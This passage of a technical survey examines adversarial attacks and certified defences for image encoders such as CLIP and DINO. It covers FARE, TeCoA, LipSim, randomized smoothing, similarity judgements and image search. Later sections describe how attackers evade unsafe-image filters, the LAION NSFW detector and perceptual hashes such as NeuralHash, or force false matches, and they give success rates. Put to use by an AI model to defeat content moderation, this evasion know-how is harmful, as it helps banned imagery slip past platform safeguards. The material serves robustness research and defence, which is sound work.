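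With many classes, the smallest limit applies, and it may not be the runner-up's. If a class that scores below the runner-up has a margin of 0.06 and its prompt is a distance of 1 from the correct one, its limit on movement is 0.06, which is smaller than the runner-up's 0.079 in the example.

The limit is so small because it is for the worst case, in which the embedding moves straight from one prompt towards the other. In an embedding with 768 entries, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/28 along any given line. A random movement of 0.5 would typically change the margin by about 0.5 × 0.632/28, or 0.011, and leave most of the original 0.05. A much smaller movement of 0.079 in the worst direction would remove all of it.

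The same proof applies to a linear probe if its learned weights replace the prompts and the unnormalized embedding replaces u. There is no comparably simple formula for a language model that takes the embedding as input.

### What FARE's theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues give a related result, Theorem 3.1, in support of FARE. Let φ₀ be the original CLIP encoder and φ the fine-tuned one. For any image x and text t,

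|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min( 2/‖φ₀(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖

The proof is short. Write a for φ₀(x) and b for φ(x). The difference between the cosines is the dot product of a text vector of length 1 with a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖, so it can't exceed the length of that second vector. Adding and subtracting a/‖b‖ splits this length into two parts:

‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖ ≤ |‖b‖ − ‖a‖| / ‖b‖ + ‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖

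Two vectors can't differ in length by more than the distance between them, so the right-hand side is at most 2‖a − b‖/‖b‖. Exchanging a and b gives the same bound with ‖a‖ in the denominator, and the theorem's bound is the smaller of the two.

The theorem compares two encoders on the same unaltered image. It explains why an encoder that stays close to CLIP on clean images should keep CLIP's zero-shot abilities. But the algebra works for any two vectors, so one can replace φ(x) with φ(z), the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of an attacked image. The result then bounds how far an attack can shift a cosine similarity from CLIP's clean value.

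This limit is too loose to be useful at the distances that Schlarmann and colleagues measured. Under attack at 4/255, FARE-4's embeddings had a mean squared distance of 81.9 from CLIP's clean ones, so the typical distance was about 9.05. At that distance, by the theorem, each cosine can change by up to 18.1/‖φ₀(x)‖. If the clean embedding had a length of 20, for example, the limit would be about 0.9, while the cosines that a zero-shot classifier compares often differ by a few hundredths.

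To protect a margin of 0.05 when both cosines can change, the clean embedding would need a length of at least 724. This bound is somewhat loose. Calculating directly from the largest possible rotation and the prompts in the earlier example lowers the required length to about 114, but CLIP's embeddings are much shorter than even that. The theorem therefore can't explain why FARE-4 still classifies many attacked images correctly. The likely reason is that attacks can't move the embedding the full distance in the most damaging direction.

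### Why attacks cannot supply the upper limit

An attack gives only a lower bound on how far an embedding can move, so even the 9.05 above may be too small. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, a weak attack greatly underestimated this movement. They attacked a defended version of CLIP under an ℓ2 bound of 8 and counted the images whose embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the clean embeddings. Ordinary PGD left 79.8% of the images above that level, while APGD, with the same bound and access to the model, left 5.4%.

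An upper limit has to come from the structure of the encoder. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, a number L for which

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L ‖z − x‖

for every pair of images. If the attacker can change the image by at most ε in ℓ2 distance, then η = Lε, and step 1 is proved. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this product quickly becomes useless. If each of 24 layers could double a distance, the product would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. Researchers have therefore either built networks with small constants by design or modified existing encoders by averaging over random noise.

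Both approaches normally give limits in ℓ2 distance, which makes their numbers hard to compare with those in earlier sections. In a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes all 150,528 values by 1/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.52. At 4/255, the ℓ2 change is 6.1. A guarantee for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. But it also covers concentrated changes that an ℓ∞ limit would exclude, such as changing a single pixel value by 127 levels.

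### Lipschitz networks

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built an image encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1. By construction, no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. They trained it to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines CLIP with two other encoders, and then fine-tuned it on human judgements of similarity.

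The guarantee also requires embeddings of length 1, and rescaling them to that length can break the Lipschitz property. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, but after rescaling they are 1.41 apart. Rescaling can't move two vectors further apart if both have a length of at least 1. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector intended to lengthen the embeddings, and gives no answer for any image whose embedding is still too short. No image in the test data had an embedding that short.

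LipSim's task is to decide which of two images, x₀ or x₁, is more similar to a reference image that an attacker may alter. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that the decision can't change within the radius

margin / ‖φ(x₀) − φ(x₁)‖

This is the same bound as for text prompts, with two images in place of the two prompts. Because L = 1, the limit on movement in embedding space also applies to the change in the image. An older general theorem would give a radius of only half the margin. If the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the new radius is more than three times as large as the older one. It also takes little computation, because it needs only the three embeddings.

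The constraint on the layers reduces performance, however. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared LipSim with encoders that had adversarial training but no guarantee. They used NIGHTS, a collection of image triplets in which people judged which of two variants looked more like the reference. The most robust version of LipSim matched the human judgment on 85.1% of clean triplets, 53.1% under an ℓ2 attack of size 3 and 32.8% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255. An encoder trained with FARE scored 90.9%, 73.2% and 72.2%.

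Only LipSim has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, but a network with a provable limit on its sensitivity can be easier to attack in practice than one without such a limit.

### Smoothing an existing encoder

Smoothing replaces φ(x) with the average embedding of many noisy copies of x:

g(x) = average of φ(x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Two nearby images have mostly overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the average embeddings of those copies can't differ much, however erratic the original encoder is.

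*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) proves that if the original embeddings have length 1, the smoothed encoder g has a Lipschitz constant of √(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.80/σ, where σ is the noise level. The paper uses g with a classifier that compares an image with the average embedding of a few examples from each class. The certified radius is the distance from g(x) to the nearest decision boundary, divided by the Lipschitz constant. If that distance is 0.079, the radius is about 0.025 at σ = 0.25 and 0.10 at σ = 1. More noise makes g smoother, but it also degrades the images and usually shrinks the distance to the boundary.

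Anyone who implements this method should check one detail. For class prototypes c₁ and c₂, the distance to the boundary is

( ‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖² ) / ( 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ )

The published formula and pseudocode square the last norm as well. For prototypes 0.632 apart, squaring it would increase the value from 0.079 to 0.125 and make the certified radius 58% too large.

The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the average can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from random samples. With a small network, Pautov and colleagues' certification took 0.04 seconds per image for 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds for 100,000. Each sample takes far longer with a large encoder such as CLIP.

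*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) limits how far an attack can move an embedding, and it doesn't require embeddings of length 1. The method outputs the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy embeddings. Suppose a ball of radius R around this center would still contain more than half of the noisy embeddings after any permitted change to the image. The smallest ball for an attacked image then has a radius of at most R. Since one ball contains more than half of the attacked image's noisy embeddings and the other contains at least half, the two balls must share a point, so their centers are at most 2R apart.

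Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled embedding with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the limit to 3R. The ball has to contain about 84% of the clean image's noisy embeddings, plus an allowance for sampling error, to cover image changes up to σ, and about 98% to cover changes up to 2σ. A guarantee of 0.079 would require R to be at most 0.026, so most noisy copies would need to have nearly identical embeddings.

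### Certified radii for CLIP

Xia and colleagues applied smoothing to CLIP and two related encoders. Their guarantee depends on how similar the noisy embeddings are, on average, to the clean one. If the average cosine is c, let S = (1 + c)/2. For any attacked image z within an ℓ2 distance of ε,

cos(g(z), φ(x)) ≥ 2N( N⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where N(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. If c = 0.90, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, then S = 0.95 and N⁻¹(S) = 1.645. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.145, N(1.145) is 0.874, and the guaranteed cosine is 0.75.

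CLIP alone is too sensitive to noise for this certification method to guarantee much. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the cosine provably stays above 0.5 was only 0.101. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction module after it, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. This raised the average radius to 0.455. Certifying each image required 10,000 noisy copies of it.

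The table shows the percentage of images with a guarantee at each of two ℓ2 radii. All certificates are for CLIP with the added modules at σ = 0.5.

| What the certificate protects | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the clean embedding above 0.5 | – | 94.3 | 37.2 |
| Classification into 50 ImageNet classes, with a trained head | 95.9 | 79.0 | 72.6 |
| Finding a correct caption among the COCO captions | 56.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

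At a radius of 0.25, almost all embeddings are provably stable by the first measure, but hardly any caption searches are. The captions are numerous and often similar, so margins are small. As the earlier example showed, a small margin can require a cosine of 0.997, so a guarantee of 0.5 is too low. An average radius of 0.455 corresponds to an average cosine under noise of roughly 0.89, which is already below 0.997, so such a search gets no certificate at any radius. Reducing the noise to σ = 0.25 raises the share of searches certified at a radius of 0.25 from 4.4% to 10.8%.

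The certified radii are larger for classification than for the embedding itself, probably because Xia and colleagues smooth the output of a trained head instead of CLIP's raw embedding, and that head must be less sensitive to noise. If so, the classification certificate applies only to that head. Xia and colleagues' own explanation is that a classifier only needs the ranking of the classes to stay the same, so the embedding can drift. This can't be the main reason here, because in any triangle formed by three class prototypes, at least one angle is 60 degrees or more, and the class at that corner needs a cosine of at least 0.5. At most two of the 50 classes can therefore tolerate a lower cosine.

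None of these radii reaches 1.52, the ℓ2 size of an ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel value by the full 1/255. For CLIP, certified methods can prove step 1 only for much smaller changes than the usual tests allow, and even then the guaranteed η is often too large for step 2.

### Movements that a head ignores

When no useful guarantee exists, an embedding attack can completely miss the most harmful images, as a toy encoder shows. Suppose an image has the embedding (0.5, 0), and a head outputs "safe" whenever the first entry is positive. The attacker can move the second entry by up to 10 or the first by up to 1, but moving one reduces how far the other can move.

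| | Embedding after the attack | Distance moved | Head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | (0.5, 10) | 10 | "safe", unchanged |
| Task attack | (−0.5, 0) | 1 | "unsafe", wrong |

The embedding attack moves the embedding as far as any permitted image can, but it leaves the head's answer unchanged. The task attack moves the embedding only a tenth as far and changes the answer. Suppose a developer trains the encoder against embedding attacks until the second entry can move by only 1.1. This reduces the largest possible movement from 10 to 1.1, but the head is exactly as vulnerable as before.

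This is consistent with the three-step argument. The head would be safe if the largest possible movement were below 0.5. Training reduced η a great deal, but not below the head's tolerance.

In Xia and colleagues' tests, only 0.6% of CLIP's embeddings kept a cosine above 0.5 under APGD with an ℓ2 bound of 16, yet the classifier was still right on 86.2% of images, compared with 86.8% at a bound of 0.5. The attack in the classification test also targeted the features rather than the classifier's error. Accuracy that barely changes while the bound grows 32-fold is a warning sign, and an attack on the task itself might well have lowered it.

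### The DINO experiments

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested whether robustness to embedding attacks carries over to the tasks built on the embeddings. They compared standard DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with a version they fine-tuned using DeACL (Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning), an existing defense that needs no labels.

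DeACL trains a copy of the original encoder to keep its embeddings of clean images similar to the original encoder's, and its embeddings of attacked images similar to its own embeddings of the clean ones. Both goals use cosine similarity, and the second has twice the weight of the first. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with attacks at 4/255.

They then froze each encoder and trained linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation, which predicts the distance from the camera to each pixel. Every attack used ε = 8/255 and 20 PGD steps of 2/255. The embedding attack, which they call EmbedAttack, started from a random point and targeted the class token for classification and the patch tokens for the other two tasks.

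For classification, the task attack was ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss. For segmentation, the attack first concentrated on pixels the model still labelled correctly and later gave more weight to the others. For depth, it maximised the error in estimated depth.

In the table, 1 is the best possible score for classification and segmentation. The depth score is an error, so lower is better.

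| Task | Standard: clean | Standard: embedding attack | Standard: task attack | DeACL: clean | DeACL: embedding attack | DeACL: task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| STL-10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
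| Segmentation, CityScapes | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

On the standard encoder, the embedding attack and the task attack look almost equally strong for classification and segmentation, as they did in Pulfer and colleagues' tests of DINOv2. On DeACL, with the same images, head and ε, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 0.73 under the embedding attack but 0.02 under the task attack. Segmentation shows the same pattern on all three datasets.

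In the depth results, the task attack raised error more than the embedding attack did, even without a defense. The embedding attack roughly doubled the standard encoder's error and the task attack tripled it. For the larger of two undefended DINOv2 models, the error rose from 0.46 to 1.29 under the embedding attack and to 2.74 under the task attack.

The low scores under the task attacks are solid evidence, because a successful attack has found images that hurt performance. This DeACL encoder is not robust at 8/255 on any of these tasks except STL-10, where it is slightly robust. The 0.73 is much less certain, because 20 PGD steps may have been too few. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's fine-tuned encoders looked perfectly stable after 10 steps and much less so after 50.

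Measuring how far the task attack's images moved the embedding would show which explanation is right. If they moved it further than the embedding attack did, the embedding attack was too weak. If they moved it less, the case resembles the toy encoder, and more steps might not help. This measurement takes one extra encoder pass per image, but Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report it.

### Why FARE survives and DeACL does not

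DeACL's inventors had found that their encoders did withstand task attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The inventors had trained, fine-tuned and tested their encoders on CIFAR-10, whereas the DINO encoders were trained on ImageNet and then tested on other datasets. The STL-10 results fit this explanation, since STL-10's images come from ImageNet and it is the only classification dataset on which DeACL clearly helped against the task attack.

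FARE's results are hard to reconcile with such a general rule. FARE also fine-tunes on ImageNet without labels, yet FARE-4 averages 32.4% accuracy on 13 other datasets under task attacks at 4/255. On ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings of the ImageNet classes look unlike the training images, it keeps 54% of its clean accuracy, compared with 47% on ImageNet itself.

Architecture doesn't explain the contrast either, because Croce and colleagues applied FARE to DINO with the same ViT-B/16 that Kowalczuk and colleagues had used. On NIGHTS, whose images are synthetic, the standard DINO encoder kept 1.1% accuracy under a task attack at 4/255, and the FARE version kept the 72.2% mentioned above. For their robust encoders, Croce and colleagues also checked that larger perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to zero, that more iterations made little difference and that Square Attack never succeeded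 where the gradient attacks had failed. These checks make obfuscated gradients an unlikely explanation for the robustness.

Their study is the closest to a later replication among the work discussed here, but it isn't a direct one because it used a different defense, a smaller ε and a task with only two possible answers. Results depend heavily on the task. On BAPPS, another collection of similarity judgements, the same FARE encoder fell from 74.4% to 23.7% at the same ε.

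Several differences between the experiments could account for the conflicting results:

- **Perturbation size.** Kowalczuk and colleagues tested at 8/255, twice the bound they had trained at. Doubling the bound also hurts FARE. A smaller CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 1/255 averaged 38.0% on the 13 datasets at that bound, 20.1% at 2/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. Doubling therefore cost about half of the robust accuracy. This probably explains part of DeACL's failure, but not a fall to 2% on CIFAR-10.
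- **Training attacks.** FARE creates new adversarial images against the current encoder at every step. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DeACL's training images as attacks on the original encoder. Training on these could teach the new encoder to resist the old one's weaknesses and leave its own untouched. But it would then be odd that the embedding attack, which had access to the new encoder, did so little damage.
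- **Distance measure.** DeACL's loss ignores the length of the embedding, while FARE's squared distance limits changes in both length and direction. The linear heads on DINO received the embedding with its length intact.
- **Heads.** FARE's zero-shot tests used fixed prompts, whereas each DINO head learned its weights from clean images and might have come to rely on fragile features. Croce and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation. When they fine-tuned the FARE version of DINO on clean NIGHTS images, its accuracy under attack rose from 72.2% to 78.2%.

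The perturbation size and the training attacks seem the most likely causes, but these experiments can't separate their effects. A controlled comparison would fine-tune the same DINO encoder with both methods, train the same heads on each resulting encoder, and run the same task attacks at 4/255 and 8/255.

An encoder can also do well on tasks without any training that directly limits how far its embeddings move. TeCoA trains only on classification errors, so it penalises a movement only if it brings the embedding closer to a wrong prompt. With the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, TeCoA kept 74.9% accuracy on NIGHTS under attack, compared with 65.4% for FARE. TeCoA was also ahead on the three other CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested. NIGHTS has no prompts or classes, so the protection carried over to a head that TeCoA had never trained for. How far an embedding moves is a poor guide to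 when robustness will transfer between tasks.

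## Decisions made by comparing two embeddings

Copy filters and image searches compare embeddings and never assign a class. In one case, this makes an embedding attack the same as a task attack: someone alters a photograph that a filter has stored and tries to upload it. The filter's score is the cosine similarity between the altered embedding and the clean one, so pushing the embedding away from its clean position lowers this score. In most other comparisons the two attacks differ, and the evaluator has to define the error before choosing an attack.

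### Decisions, errors and scores

Let s(a, b) be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a and b. Each score in the table is positive when the system is correct and negative when it makes the error.

| Decision | Rule | Error | Score that the attacker lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative test | Choose whichever of images a and b is more similar to a reference r | Choosing b when people chose a | s(r, a) − s(r, b) |
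| Threshold, true match | Report a match if s(r, q) ≥ τ | Evasion: missing the match | s(r, q) − τ |
| Threshold, unrelated images | Report a match if s(r, q) ≥ τ | Forced false match | τ − s(r, q) |
| Search | List stored images by their similarity to a query q | An irrelevant image comes first | Highest similarity of a relevant image − highest similarity of an irrelevant one |

An attacker who wants to upload a banned picture again needs evasion, while one who wants to get an innocent picture blocked, or to pass as another person at a face check, needs a false match. Raising the threshold τ makes false matches harder to force and evasion easier. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would never miss a match, so resistance to evasion means little unless the evaluator also reports false matches at the same threshold.

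Published percentages can also have different denominators. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts an evasion only if the system matched the query before the attack. Suppose 90 of 100 true copies match before an attack and 45 still match afterwards. The attack success rate is 50% (45 of 90), but robust accuracy is 45% (45 of 100) because it also counts the ten original misses as failures.

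### Fitting AutoAttack's components to a comparison

Croce and colleagues treat the two similarities in a two-alternative test as the logits of a two-class classifier and alter the reference image. If people chose image a, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = s(r, a) − s(r, b)

The cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin m falls. Because APGD uses only the direction of the gradient and whether the loss went up, it steps through the same images with either cross-entropy or the plain margin, apart from rounding differences, and running both is redundant.

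DLR can't run on two classes because Croce and Hein's formula needs at least three scores, and the targeted version needs four. Users have reported that AutoAttack then stops with an indexing error that doesn't make the cause clear. Leaving DLR out weakens the test only slightly here. Targeted DLR is strong largely because it tries nine wrong classes in turn, and a two-alternative test has only one wrong answer. DLR's insensitivity to scale doesn't matter much either, because two cosines never differ by more than 2, which is too small a difference for rounding to erase the gradient.

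A threshold decision has only one similarity, but τ can serve as the second logit. "Match" wins when s(r, q) is at least τ, and the decision boundary lies where the two are equal. This supplies the boundary that FAB and other minimum-norm attacks need and a bare encoder lacks. The estimated distance to it under an ℓ∞ bound is

|s(r, q) − τ| / (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of s)

For example, if the similarity is 0.96, the threshold 0.90 and the sum 4, the distance is 0.015 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or just under 4/255. If the query is an exact copy of the stored image, the similarity is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero. The attack then needs a random start, as does any attack that moves an embedding away from its clean position.

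A search can return many different wrong answers. If exactly one stored image is correct, the evaluator can treat each stored image as a class, use its similarity to the query as the class score, and run all of AutoAttack. If several stored images are correct, the evaluator can attack the score in the table.

Average precision, the usual measure of search quality, doesn't work as a loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It depends only on the order of the results, and a tiny change in the similarities normally leaves that order unchanged. For example, if a query has two correct images and they appear in first and fourth place, the share of correct results is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so average precision is the mean of the two, 0.75.

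### Which image the attacker controls

Most tests keep the stored image fixed and alter the query, because an attacker can usually upload something but can't access the system's records. In two-alternative tests, Croce and colleagues alter the reference because this affects its similarity to both options, whereas altering one option affects only one similarity.

An attacker can sometimes supply both images, for instance by registering one and later submitting the other, and can then move both embeddings. Suppose the bound ε allows the attacker to rotate any embedding by up to 15 degrees. If the two images start out identical, altering one can lower their similarity to cos 15°, or about 0.97, while altering both in opposite directions can lower it to cos 30°, or about 0.87. A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would withstand the first attack but not the second. A test that keeps the stored image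 fixed therefore doesn't cover a system that lets untrusted users add stored images.

An attacker who can't see the stored images can still push the query's embedding away from its clean position, or towards examples of the target category that the attacker has collected. Croce and colleagues attacked searches and filters in these ways, so the attacker in those tests is weaker than the one in their two-alternative tests.

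### Results on human similarity judgements

Croce and colleagues tested standard and adversarially trained encoders on two collections of human judgements. NIGHTS contains triplets of detailed synthetic images that differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of real photographs, and people judged which of two distorted versions looked more like the original. Croce and colleagues attacked the encoders using APGD with cross-entropy for 100 iterations at 4/255, the same bound used to train the robust encoders. The table shows the percentage of the encoders' choices that matched people's.

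| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 0.1 |
| with FARE | 87.2 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 14.2 |
| with TeCoA | 89.1 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 21.5 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
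| with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

Every standard encoder failed almost completely under attack, as did DreamSim, the similarity measure that LipSim approximates with a provable guarantee of robustness. DreamSim was trained on NIGHTS and agreed with human judgments on 96.2% of the clean NIGHTS test triplets, but on only 0.5% under attack.

The results for robust encoders on NIGHTS look dependable. For the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B, accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 iterations.

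On BAPPS, all the robust encoders in the table scored well below 50% under attack. Always choosing the first image would score about 50%, with or without an attack. The two options in BAPPS are distorted versions of the same patch, so their embeddings are probably close together and the margins small. The attacker also altered the patches after they were enlarged from 64 by 64 to 224 by 224 pixels, which allows finer changes than altering the original patch would. Calling an encoder a "robust perceptual metric" is therefore not very informative unless the comparisons it has to make are named.

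### Why adversarial training raised clean accuracy

The clean scores in the table are surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. FARE lowered the ConvNeXt-B encoder's zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 71.8% to 62.6%, but raised its clean accuracy on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 90.6%.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny pixel changes can alter, and that the remaining features are more closely related to what people see. They cite earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do. This explanation is plausible because cosine similarity has no learned weights that could reduce the effect of an irrelevant feature, so anything that changes the embedding also affects the comparison.

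The fine-tuning results partly support this explanation. When Croce and colleagues trained a small head on NIGHTS without changing the encoders, the gap between standard and FARE ConvNeXt-B shrank from 3.4 to 2.3 points. When they fine-tuned the encoders themselves with LoRA, the gap nearly disappeared, with the standard version scoring 95.4% and the FARE version 95.3%. So the standard encoder had much of the necessary information, but plain cosine similarity underweighted it. Under attack, however, the fine-tuned standard encoder scored 0.0% and the FARE version 85.6%.

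Extra training on ImageNet alone can't explain FARE's improvement. FARE's loss compares the new encoder with the original, so without attacks the loss would start at zero and the weights wouldn't change. The cause is less clear for TeCoA, which also learns from ImageNet labels.

The benefit doesn't extend to every comparison. On THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three pictures, FARE raised ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy only from 50.7% to 51.2%, and TeCoA lowered it to 48.1%. Clean accuracy also fell in landmark searches. Suppressing fine detail probably helps when people ignore that detail and hurts when the detail identifies the building.

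### Image search and unsafe-image filters

Croce and colleagues tested search on photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. The attack moved the query's embedding away from its original position, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and without using the stored images.

They also built a filter for pornographic images. It compares each upload with 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images and assigns the label of the nearest one. The suggestive images serve as a buffer for uncertain cases. The attacker, who has the encoder but not these 1,500 images, collects 16 other images of the target class and moves the upload's embedding towards them using 200 iterations of APGD at 8/255. The attacker may aim to make an unsafe image look safe, which is evasion, or a safe one look unsafe, which is a forced false match.

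In the table, the search columns give mean average precision, and the filter columns give the percentage of images with the correct label. Each cell shows the clean result and then the result under attack.

| Encoder | Oxford search | Paris search | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 44.7 → 0.9 | 74.6 → 2.4 | 91.6 → 4.2 | 89.4 → 1.0 |
| with FARE | 42.2 → 33.4 | 64.1 → 58.6 | 92.2 → 75.0 | 88.6 → 50.6 |
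| with TeCoA | 34.1 → 32.1 | 58.8 → 57.4 | 79.0 → 70.4 | 74.2 → 46.6 |
| DreamSim | 44.5 → 0.8 | 69.4 → 3.2 | 95.6 → 5.4 | 88.6 → 0.8 |

FARE does better than TeCoA in every column here, although TeCoA was ahead on NIGHTS and BAPPS. FARE's clean results are much closer to standard CLIP's, presumably because its training keeps embeddings near their original positions. Each landmark search has only 70 queries, so differences of a few points may be chance. Evading the FARE filter was much harder than forcing a false match. A developer who worries mainly about missing unsafe images may accept the risk of false matches, but an attacker could use them to flood the filter with false alarms.

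These attacks don't use the stored images, so an attacker who knows those images could probably do more damage. Knowing more of the system made a large difference in a test of the LAION NSFW detector, a small trained head on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. The detector removed 176 million images, about 3%, from LAION-5B, a public collection of image-text pairs. It recognised 99.6% of unsafe images when they were unaltered. An attack on the encoder alone reduced this to 28.2%, and an attack through both the encoder and the head reduced it to zero.

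Croce and colleagues also combined the LAION detector with the FARE filter, rejecting an image if either one flagged it. They attacked the two separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one attack failed. By this count, the combination caught 91.0% of unsafe images, compared with 82.8% for the FARE filter alone when the only labels are safe and unsafe. They call this a lower bound on the combined robustness, since a single image has to fool both detectors. This holds only if each attack is as strong as possible, but the attack on the LAION detector ignored its head, and the stronger attack fooled it every time. With the stronger attack, the same calculation gives 82.8%. The true figure could still be higher, because fooling both detectors with one image may be hard.

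Combining the detectors has the opposite effect on safe images, because the attacker then needs to fool only one detector to get a safe image blocked. The LAION detector alone passed 98.2% of safe images, while the combination passed 89.6% without an attack and 9.3% under attack.

In another filtering test, the FARE filter still caught 92.4% of gun photographs under attack at 8/255, compared with 9.9% for standard CLIP. This result probably overstates FARE's robustness, because the photographs came from the ImageNet training set, on which FARE was adversarially trained.

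### Perceptual hashing

Platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise new uploads of known pictures. A deep perceptual hash converts an embedding into a short string of bits that is quick to compare. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes how Apple's NeuralHash does this with a 128 by 96 matrix that defines 96 hyperplanes, or flat surfaces through the embedding space. Each bit records which side of one hyperplane the embedding lies on. Two images match if few enough of their bits differ.

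A small change in the embedding usually flips no bits, so the hash has no useful gradient. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, avoided this problem by attacking the values just before they are converted to bits. They used APGD this way both to train and to test DinoHash, their 96-bit hash based on DINOv2.

They give 8 differing bits as an example of a matching limit. If the bits of unrelated images agree only by chance, like independent coin flips, the probability that two such images match is about 2 in 10¹⁸. This probability doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks. An attacker who starts with an exact copy needs to flip 9 bits to evade the match. To force a false match with a typical unrelated image, the attacker starts with about 48 differing bits and has to make about 40 of them agree. Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes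 are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to change at least half of the bits. With a limit of 8, this greatly overstates how many bits an attacker has to change to evade a match.

In one test, DinoHash scored 62.0% robustness at a perturbation bound (ε) of 4/255 and 64.8% at 8/255, while NeuralHash scored almost zero at both. True robustness can't rise with ε, because an attacker with the larger bound can use every image that the smaller one permits. The attack at 8/255 was therefore weaker than it could have been, which also casts some doubt on the result at 4/255.

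Sun and colleagues provide broader evidence. They attacked eight deep perceptual hashes on three collections of images, and evasion succeeded in 98.6% of white-box attempts and 20.6% of black-box attempts on average. Their defense, DualShield, reduced these rates to 11.8% and 1.3% without retraining the hashes. It has two parts:

- Before someone publishes a photograph, DualShield adds an imperceptible change that helps ordinary variants of the photograph match it more clearly, while unrelated images still don't match. The system stores this hardened version.
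- When a query arrives, the system adds random noise to the query and the stored image many times, compares them each time and takes a majority vote.

If at least a share p of the noisy comparisons are matches, the vote's result is guaranteed not to reverse under any ℓ2 change to the query smaller than σN⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and N⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.885 give a radius of 0.30. Sun and colleagues' certified radii were about 0.3 for all eight hashes. An attack that changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size about five times as large. The evidence for robustness to changes beyond the certified radii comes from the attacks they tried.

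The guarantee treats the stored image as fixed, and the hardening works only if the attacker starts from the hardened picture. That condition is realistic for a photographer's new work, but not for harmful pictures that were already circulating when the platform first stored them, because attackers still have the originals.

### Character edits and text encoders

The attacks so far have altered pixels, which can change by small amounts. There is no character halfway between "a" and "b", so a gradient step on a sentence generally leads to something that isn't text, and PGD and APGD don't apply directly. *Robustness in Both Domains* instead limits the attacker to k character edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The smallest number of edits that turns one sentence into another is their *Levenshtein distance*.

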